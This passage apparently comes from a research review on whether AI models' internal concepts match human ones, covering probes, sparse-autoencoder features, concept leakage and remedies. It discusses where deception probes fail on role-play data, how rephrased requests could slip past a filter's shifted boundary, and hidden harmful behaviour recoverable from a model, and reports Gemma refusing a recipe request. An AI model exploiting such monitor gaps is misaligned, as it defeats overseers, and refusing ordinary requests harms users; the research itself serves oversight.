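where x is an embedding, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The list w is the concept direction, because moving an embedding along it raises the score. The inspector treats the concept as present when s(x) is above a cutoff, usually 0. If the examples include only clear cases, many cutoffs separate them equally well, so nothing ties the probe's boundary to the human one.

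The direction also depends on the layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) tested whether the concept "cross" made a network more or less likely to choose a given class. The influence appeared positive when measured with the direction from one layer and negative with the direction from the next.

**Sparse autoencoders** split each embedding into many parts, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder calculates the features f and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

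f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalizing active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied autoencoders with up to 34 million features to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token.

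Nobody chooses these features in advance. Usually, a language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a label for it. The inspector then assumes that the feature is active for everything the label covers and for nothing else.

Features also depend partly on the autoencoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts. For a common type of autoencoder, only about 47 to 67% of features had a close counterpart in another run, depending on the model. A labeled feature may therefore reflect a category that the autoencoder created, just as clustering can create color categories in evenly spaced embeddings.

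### Four mismatches

Suppose an inspector calls hues up to 200° "green", and a model has a variable labeled "green". The variable could fail to match the inspector's category in four ways.

| Mismatch | When the variable is active | The inspector's error |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted boundary | For hues up to 210° | Takes hues between 200° and 210° for green |
| Finer division | For leaf greens but not mint greens | Concludes that a mint-green object isn't green |
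| Coarser division | For greens and blues | Takes blues for greens, and affects both when suppressing the variable |
| Category that cuts across | For ripe-looking things, including green pears and red apples but not green paint | Makes both kinds of error, even on clear greens |

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was narrower than its label. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, labeled it as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label never activated it. The feature responded to material about one programming language, Dart. An inspector who relied on the label and saw that the feature was inactive might have wrongly concluded that a text had nothing to do with web development.

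Whether a category is too coarse depends on its label. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. The unit represents one concept if the label is "mammal" but two if the labels are species. A coarse category can also be adequate for a particular decision. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) describes a model that classifies a scene as dangerous when children are playing soccer next to railway tracks. If the model's variable for railway tracks also covered tram tracks, the variable's label would be wrong, but the warning would still make sense.

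A category that cuts across human ones is harder to notice, because the inspector may have no word for it. An inspector who knew only "in" and "on", for example, would have no word for the category of tight fit that a Korean verb names. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect such a missing concept. They imagine a traveler who believes that the Earth is flat and expects every step toward the North Pole to lead away from the South Pole. Going down into the Earth brings the traveler closer to both poles, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

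The proposed test compares the signs of similarities. Let Z(r, l) be the similarity between two known concepts, and S(r, j) and S(l, j) their similarities to an unlabeled direction j. The three conflict if

sign Z(r, l) ≠ sign [S(r, j) × S(l, j)].

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Both also oppose depth, and the product of those two negative values is positive, so its sign differs from Z's. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, Parisini and colleagues found a stronger conflict on the round Earth when they weighted similarity by its relevance to the model's task (p = 0.005). Ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish the two (p = 0.12), so an inspector who compared directions in the usual way could overlook the missing concept.

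### A boundary six steps away

In an invented example, requests to a model lie on a 100-step scale from harmless to harmful. People consider a request harmful from step 60 upward, but the model's variable labeled "harmful" activates only from step 66. An inspector who relies on the variable misreads requests at steps 60 through 65 as harmless and gets all the others right.

| Where the requests fall | Share of all requests misread | Share of harmful requests missed |
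|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole scale | 6% | 15% |
| Half evenly between 50 and 70, the rest evenly elsewhere | 15% | 34% |
| None between 50 and 70 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, half of the requests are spread over 20 steps, or 2.5% per step, so the six misread steps contain 15% of all requests. About 44% of all requests are harmful in that case, so the inspector misses about a third of the harmful ones.

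Average accuracy hides this problem. On evenly spread requests, the variable is 94% accurate, the same as a variable that has the right boundary but makes random errors on 6% of requests. If requests later concentrate near the boundary, the random errors stay at 6%, while errors from the shifted boundary rise to 15%. Users could cause this by rephrasing harmful requests until a filter lets them through. If the test includes only clear cases, the shifted boundary causes no errors.

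Another common measure, AUROC, does not depend on where the boundary is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model's score rises steadily along the scale, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1 even when the inspector misses a third of the harmful requests.

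### Information that leaks through concept scores

Concept scores in a bottleneck model are usually numbers such as 0.83 rather than a plain yes or no, and the exact value can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the model's representation of a concept, C is the concept's true label and Y is the answer. The representation leaks if it carries more information about the answer than the true label does. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict that a person is male. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out, an inspector can't interpret a leaking score as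 the probability that the concept is present. A cutoff of 0.5 then has no clear meaning either.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined leakage on the standard benchmark, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained classifiers only on people's notes about which of 112 concepts each photograph showed. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%, so the notes leave much of the models' accuracy unexplained. The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and yes-or-no notes omit details that a model can detect.

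The usual training labels explain part of the gap. Developers give all photographs of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, even when a bird's beak or tail is hidden. These labels agree with the notes on individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet two common models matched the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. The models probably recognized the species and filled in its usual traits, so their high concept accuracy is poor evidence that they judge beaks as people do.

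Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. A probe recovered the species from the scores 72% of the time when they could use the whole image, 43% when each could use only a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Even with 33-pixel patches, a model trained on species-wide labels often used the head to predict concepts about the body, presumably because the head reveals the species. Its strongest evidence was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts.

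The researchers also tested a concept embedding model, which passes on a list of numbers for each concept as well as its score. When they blurred the body part a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species 19% of the time, and someone watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

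Leakage can also make corrections misleading. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the second stage learns to use it as evidence about the species. An inspector who corrects the score to match the beak may then shift the model's prediction toward the wrong species. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but did not test corrections directly. They also accept that some leakage can be harmless, or even necessary, when the chosen concepts omit information that matters for the task.

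Some designs avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by retraining models after shuffling the concept labels among the images. If a model relies on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should then fall to chance. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an existing one leaked strongly.

A low leakage score doesn't by itself mean that an inspector can oversee a model through its concepts, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much extra information about the answer the concept scores carried in four model designs, and found values from 0.002 to 0.108. The lowest value came from a design that predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores leak very little, but they don't show the inspector how the model reached its decision.

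### Feature labels at the edges

Labels for sparse-autoencoder features predict the features' activity only moderately well. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model use each label to predict how active the feature would be at each token. For a small model, Pythia-160M, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the collection of texts. When the language model instead had to tell texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't, the AUROC averaged 0.66 to 0.69.

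The second test compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts, much like a color test that uses only clear greens and random colors. Labels would probably do worse on texts near a feature's boundary. Results for single features were also unstable, which the averages don't show. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new sample of texts, the ten features with the best scores overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as expected by chance. An inspector who relies on one feature therefore needs to check its label separately.

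In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to judge the labels of 16,384 features from the language model Gemma-2-9b. Each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest. This process rated 45 to 51% of the features as well explained. When one of the researchers later reviewed 233 features more slowly, the classifier's judgments scored only 0.23 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those features were harder than usual, but the overall percentages are still rough estimates.

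Some labels look right because people check only the examples that activate the feature. In Kim and colleagues' study, one feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate for its examples, and an expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two features.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains how such gaps arise. It describes an autoencoder feature for Gemma-2-2B that was active for words starting with S but not for "short". Ideally, "short" would activate both this feature and a more specific one for the word itself. But training penalizes active features, so the autoencoder stores the first-letter information in the "short" feature and leaves the general one inactive. Gemma can still spell "short", so the gap comes from the autoencoder, not the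 model.

The general feature had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 falls when a feature misses cases or is active for wrong ones. Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in every language-model autoencoder they tested. Which letter a word starts with is clear-cut, so the gaps can't come from vagueness in the human concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed cases without labels. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 were active for at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those for at most a fifth.

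Bad imitations can't explain most of the failures. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of failed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples. Most features did well on this test, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones and ones that did not respond reliably to shortened texts. The remaining features may have been simpler than average.

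Labels also fit strong activity better than weak activity. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was strongly active almost only for references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but weakly active for other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Weak activity could mean that the model is unsure, that the text is about something related, or that the label is slightly wrong. They are not very concerned about this because strong activity affects the model's behavior most. An inspector still has to choose an activity cutoff, and the label doesn't indicate where it should be.

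A better test of a category's edges would use closely matched pairs of images. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a language model reads the description of a visual feature and predicts which of two images will activate the feature more. An experimenter could choose pairs whose images fall just on either side of the human boundary, then compare the language model's accuracy on those pairs with its accuracy on typical examples.

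### Does oversight need shared concepts?

An engineer could reply that oversight needs reliable predictions rather than shared concepts. A smoke detector has no concept of fire, but people trust it because its alarm usually means something is burning. If a variable reliably predicts harmful behavior, its exact boundary and label may not matter.

This reply works well for a shifted boundary. In the example with harmful requests, moving the cutoff from 66 to 60 would remove all the errors. The engineer would need human judgments of requests near the boundary to know how far to move it, but many tests leave those requests out. Engineers can also repair a division that is too fine by combining features. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and a probe that used both predicted the first letter much better than a probe that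 used only one.

A new cutoff can't fix the other two mismatches. If a variable responds equally to greens and blues, no cutoff will separate them. The engineer needs another variable, or a new word for the category the model uses.

Reliable predictions must also hold for cases unlike those in the test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five probes trained to detect deception. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, three had a perfect AUROC of 1. On two other datasets combined, the best probe reached only 0.722.

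The probes' best AUROC was 0.992 on one dataset and 0.706 on the other, which contained role-playing. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical, so only the instructions showed whether an answer was deceptive. In the role-playing data, the deception was in the content of the answers. The probes may therefore have learned a category closer to "instructed to deceive" than to "deceptive". A similar probe on a larger model reached 0.964 on the role-playing data, so this failure is not inevitable.

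Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also found that deception is not a single category for probes. One general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. They recommend that organizations decide which types of deception concern them and use a probe for each. To get reliable predictions, engineers still have to find out how the label "deception" differs from the categories their probes detect.

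The reply is weaker when people change a variable rather than just read it, because they then rely on the label to predict the effect. Large changes often have the expected effect. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they raised a feature for errors in code, Claude produced an error message for code that had no errors. These are extreme changes to features with clear labels, so they provide little evidence about small corrections near a boundary.

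### Whose language supplies the labels

Two inspectors can read the same label differently. If their languages place the boundary for "harmful" at 60 and 66 on a 100-point scale, they will disagree about 6% of evenly spread requests, whatever the model does. The model's boundary at 66 matches the second inspector's, so moving it to 60 would correct the errors the first inspector sees but introduce errors by the second's standard.

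Translating the label doesn't solve the problem, because the translation may suggest a finer or coarser category than the original even though the variable hasn't changed. Russian, for example, has no single word for "blue", and the Argentine Spanish word "frasco" covers more containers than "jar" does.

Templeton and colleagues checked one feature across languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each language they tried. But the bridge is a single object that every language can name, so the check doesn't show whether a feature labeled "rude", for instance, would fit what speakers of different languages consider rude.

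Inspectors can disagree even when they share a language and training. Kim and colleagues' three experts received the same half-hour tutorial, but their agreement about which labels were adequate was moderate to substantial (0.48 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They differed mainly in how strict they were.

None of these studies compared inspectors who speak different languages, so the size of the problem is unknown. One precaution would be to attach borderline examples to each label and show what share of each language's speakers apply the word to each example. Inspectors could then see where their usage differs from other people's and from the model's.

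### From color to deception and harm

Researchers have measured color boundaries in vision models and compared them with people's. None of the studies described so far did the same for deception or harm, by varying cases in small steps and comparing a model's boundary with a human one. Direct tests of feature labels, concept scores and deception probes provide evidence that the labels miss cases, the scores leak and the probes can fail on new data. This evidence doesn't depend on the color studies, and it doesn't show that shifted boundaries cause the failures.

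Several conclusions are therefore inferences from color:

- Models and people will agree on typical cases of harm and disagree mostly near the boundary.
- Speakers of different languages will put the boundary of a word such as "harmful" in different places, as they do with color words.
- A match on typical cases of deception will overstate the match on all cases.

The last of these is the safest, because labels and probes have already shown the same pattern with other concepts. The first is the most doubtful, because deception depends on what a speaker knows and intends, so mismatches could occur far from any boundary, as they can with containers. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about lying and harm, and may match human usage of these words better than an image-trained network matches human usage of color words.

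A feature's boundary might also match a human concept that is the wrong one for oversight. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. A feature could identify discussions of lying exactly as people would and still be inactive when the model lies.

An experimenter could test the first inference with a series of short dialogues that shifts gradually from an honest answer to a misleading omission to a lie. Speakers of several languages would judge each dialogue, and the experimenter would compare the boundaries they draw with those of a deception probe. A second series, with the same wording but different information about what the speaker knew, would show whether the probe responds to deception or only to language that often goes with it.

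## Whether shared concepts can be expected, and what to do without them

It would be much easier to oversee a model through named concepts if capable models learned human concepts on their own. Two hypotheses predict something close to this. To the extent they are wrong, engineers can change the model, coin words for its concepts, teach those concepts to inspectors, or leave borderline cases unlabeled.

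### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth sets out the first hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone who wants to predict its effect on distant things usually needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth argues that most systems can be summarized in this way, and that human concepts are typically short summaries of what matters far away. Because the summaries depend more on the world than on the observer, many kinds of learners should end up with roughly the same ones. In a set of slides, Wentworth adds that science could not work as it does unless such summaries often existed.

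The success of science shows that useful summaries exist, but not that there is only one good set. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter makes this distinction and points out that alignment becomes much easier only if there is a single good set. The commenter doubts that there is, because languages, cultures and even rival schools within a science use different abstractions. Another suggests that "trees" is more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", which may depend on human instincts and their evolutionary history. A third describes Polynesian navigators who tracked their progress by imagining a third island and its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, because their own idea of navigation didn't include imagining an island for this purpose.

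A reply in the thread defends the hypothesis by arguing that natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily close together. On this view, a tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow, but everyone who has the concept means the same thing by it. If abstractions weren't discrete, the argument goes, nobody could learn a word from a few examples, because too many slightly different meanings would fit them.

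So far, the case for expecting shared concepts rests more on argument than on experiment. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review, formally proves several of Wentworth's theoretical results but criticizes the research program's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption come from the same event, so models that learn well from either should represent the event similarly. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase with scale because few representations suit many tasks at once, large networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

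They also give a mathematical version for an idealized world. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with similarities equal, up to a constant, to

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If images and text both recorded every event without losing anything, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Real captions leave out a great deal. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that language models agreed better with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

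In one test, they derived similarities between colors from how often the colors occurred together in photographs, and compared these with similarities from language models. Both sets of similarities gave an arrangement of colors that resembled CIELAB. That supports a shared layout of colors, but CIELAB has no category boundaries, so the test can't show that the systems share categories.

In a broader test of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by measuring the share of nearest neighbors they had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbors per item and 1,024 image-caption pairs, that is 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, against about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open how much of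 the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise.

Some of the other evidence for convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide networks get high scores on some measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks also have more layers, which gives researchers more chances to find a good match. To correct for both, they shuffled which caption went with which picture and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

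max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured the match between models with centered kernel alignment, which compares whole tables of similarities, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured the match by shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change both the scale of the structure and the property being compared at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet agree on what the representations are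 converging to.

Two models can have the same nearest neighbors for every item and still divide the items into different categories. Suppose eight color chips lie in a row, one unit apart except for a single gap of 1.5 units, which comes after chip 4 in one model and after chip 5 in the other. Every chip has the same two nearest neighbors in both models, so their neighbor agreement is a perfect 1. But if each model's category boundary is at its largest gap, the models put chip 5 in different categories.

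Models could also converge with one another without converging with people. *MAME*, a comparison of human and network vision, reports strong agreement on high-level image features but a mismatch in low-level processing. Chess provides better evidence of convergence with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports finding many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

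### The case that models have concepts people lack

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to persist. They argue that models may have become more like people while approaching human ability, but will become less like people as they surpass it. In one of their examples, the program AlphaGo surprised human experts with move 37 of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They also point out that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically change a model's answer.

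Hewitt and colleagues also warn that familiar labels hide differences between a model's concepts and human ones. Researchers found a network unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit matches human ideas of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that its meaning is still unknown.

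Their examples do not fully support their conclusion. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and a surprising move does not establish this. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that superhuman play can come from computing power alone, or from new ways of using existing knowledge. Odd reactions to prompts do show a difference, but it may be an error rather than a useful concept.

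The two sides are partly compatible, because AlphaZero could have most human chess concepts and also some that people lack. For oversight, the harder question is whether a concept that seems shared has the same boundary in the model as in people, and neither side has much evidence about that.

### What color can settle

Speakers of different languages have nearly the same eyes and brains and live in the same world, so they have more in common with each other than any network has with them. They still draw different color boundaries, so a shared world and shared senses do not guarantee identical categories. The efficient artificial color systems that resembled no human language suggest that this is because many divisions of the same colors work about equally well.

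Color is also evidence against the claim that concepts are discrete, at least at their edges. The two students in Beijing drew boundaries between green and blue that were 25° apart, and other people could draw theirs anywhere in between. But the claim may hold for the broad layout of categories, because the same few naming systems recur in unrelated languages. If so, engineers could expect a model to have a category like "green", but not necessarily with the same boundaries as their own.

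Color may understate how far concepts converge elsewhere. Few animals fall halfway between a dog and a cat, so learners have an obvious place to separate them, whereas colors run continuously from green to blue. Results about color also can't show whether models have useful concepts that people lack in fields such as chess or medicine. Nobody knows whether deception has a clear boundary, as dogs and cats do, or shades gradually into other concepts, as green does into blue.

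### Training the model toward human judgments

The most direct remedy is to change the model's concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for objects in the following steps.

1. Take an existing vision model as a teacher, and learn a linear transformation of its embeddings that predicts which of three objects people pick as the odd one out. The transformation also learns how uncertain people's choices are.
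2. Apply the teacher to ImageNet photographs and cluster the results.
3. Draw many sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and have the teacher estimate the probability of each choice.
4. Train other vision models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The first step changes only how the experimenter reads the teacher, not the network itself. The last step changes the other models' representations. In one model, for example, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colors and textures, but afterward they were closer to other animals.

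The researchers tested the models on new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people.

| Task | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models can score higher than the level of agreement among people because the test compares them with the majority answer, which individuals often don't give. The largest gains were for broad categories. At category boundaries, many models were already close to the human level, so training had less to improve. The boundary task used images of objects rather than a series that changed in small steps, so it doesn't show whether this training would move a boundary such as the one between green and blue.

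The training also helped models learn new classes from one example each, improving accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that the models ignore the context of a judgment, that people and cultures differ, and that human judgments contain flaws a model may copy. Training a model to match human similarity judgments could also weaken a useful concept that the model has and people lack.

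An overseer could check the result against human judgments of borderline cases not used in training, preferably from speakers of several languages. A higher similarity score would not be enough, because similarities can improve while a boundary stays in the wrong place. Since the training changes the model's embeddings, engineers would also have to retrain their probes and recheck the labels on the model's features.

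### Coining words for the model's concepts

Engineers can instead add a word to the model's vocabulary without changing any existing weights. They start with a copy of an unrelated existing word's embedding. They then put the new word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", pair the requests with answers that show the concept, and adjust only the new embedding until the model tends to produce such answers. The model still behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

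In a 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried this on one of the model's own concepts. They had the language model Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" this word, the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused one request for a tiramisu recipe. The word showed that Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly.

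Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested seven simple concepts on a small version of Gemma 3. They also asked the model what each new word meant, had a stronger model summarize the replies, and put the summary in place of the word. If the summary explained the word, it should have had a similar effect. They measured each effect as

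(score − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score).

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words mostly worked, and so did many of the descriptions. Some descriptions worked on models, but a person reading them would not have guessed their effect. For the single-sentence concept, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

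A description can also pass the test without having the right meaning. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but its instructions included replying with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but in a different way from a confident false statement. An overseer should therefore compare individual answers as well as average scores.

A better check would test borderline cases of the word. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tests how far vision-language models extend an invented name by showing them a new object with that name, then increasingly altered versions of it. The same design would work for a learned word. If engineers trained a word on a model's category of blue-green chips, they could ask the model whether the word applies to chips whose colors fall between the training examples and other colors, then compare the answers with how the model groups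 those chips without the word.

Such a word gives people a new way to refer to a concept but leaves the concept unchanged. It may not refer to a concept the model already had, because the training examples could define a new mixture of several. Removing a word doesn't necessarily change what the model has learned, either. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models to tie harmful behavior to a learned word, then removed the word. This hid the behavior but didn't delete it. In two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could recover some of it by searching for prompts.

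### Teaching people the model's concepts

If a concept is useful but has no human name, people may be able to learn it from examples. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few nonzero values as possible, such that

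v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers for the chosen and the worse line. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and if examples of it helped another AI system learn.

In one example, AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, whereas most players would keep attacking the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero's plan is slow but keeps its advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as maneuvers that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

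The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives percentages that correspond to the following counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
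| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 46% correct. However, the sample was small, the puzzles before and after may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group practiced without AlphaZero's solutions. "Correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move, which a player can do without understanding the reason for it. Conversely, the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

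Teaching changes the inspector's concepts without changing the model's. To test whether it worked, an overseer could ask inspectors to predict the model's behavior in new cases where the new concept and the nearest familiar one lead to different predictions. A control group should study the same number of unrelated examples. Teaching English speakers the Korean category of tight fit would be a convenient trial, because Korean speakers could judge whether they had learned it.

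The main drawback of teaching inspectors a model's category is the expert time it takes, and the result may not last. In the laboratory experiments where each participant learned invented color words from the one before, people gradually changed random categories into more familiar ones. Inspectors who teach one another a model's category could distort it in the same way, so each new inspector should learn from the model's own examples.

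### Reporting the boundary as uncertain

Sometimes an overseer needs neither a new concept nor a new word. If people and a model disagree only near a boundary, the system can withhold the label there and send those cases to a person. For a speaker whose answers follow the S-shaped curve used in Beijing, the hues called "blue" between 10% and 90% of the time run from

α − 2.2β to α + 2.2β,

where α is the boundary and β sets how gradually the answers change. A band for a whole group has to be wider, because speakers' boundaries differ.

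The amount of review needed depends on how many cases fall inside the band. In the earlier example of harmful requests, people's boundary was at step 60 and the model's was at step 66. Withholding labels from steps 60 through 65 would remove every error, but 6% of requests would need review if they were evenly spread. An overseer who knew the boundaries less exactly might choose steps 55 through 69 instead, and would then have to review 15% of evenly spread requests, or 38% if half of all requests fell between steps 50 and 70.

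Using the model's own uncertainty to set the band would take less work, but it would succeed only if the model is unsure about the same cases as people. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing models' uncertainty with how long people took to choose the odd one out. For broad categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the models were trained to match human judgments, and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterward. But slow answers are only a rough sign of uncertainty, and the experiment did not test whether withholding labels prevents mistakes.

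Withholding labels changes what the system reports but leaves the model's concept unchanged. To check the band, an overseer should have people judge a sample of the cases that still receive labels, especially those just outside it. The overseer should also track the share of cases without labels, because a system that withheld every label would make no errors. The band offers little protection when the model's category cuts across the human one, because the errors can then lie far from any boundary.
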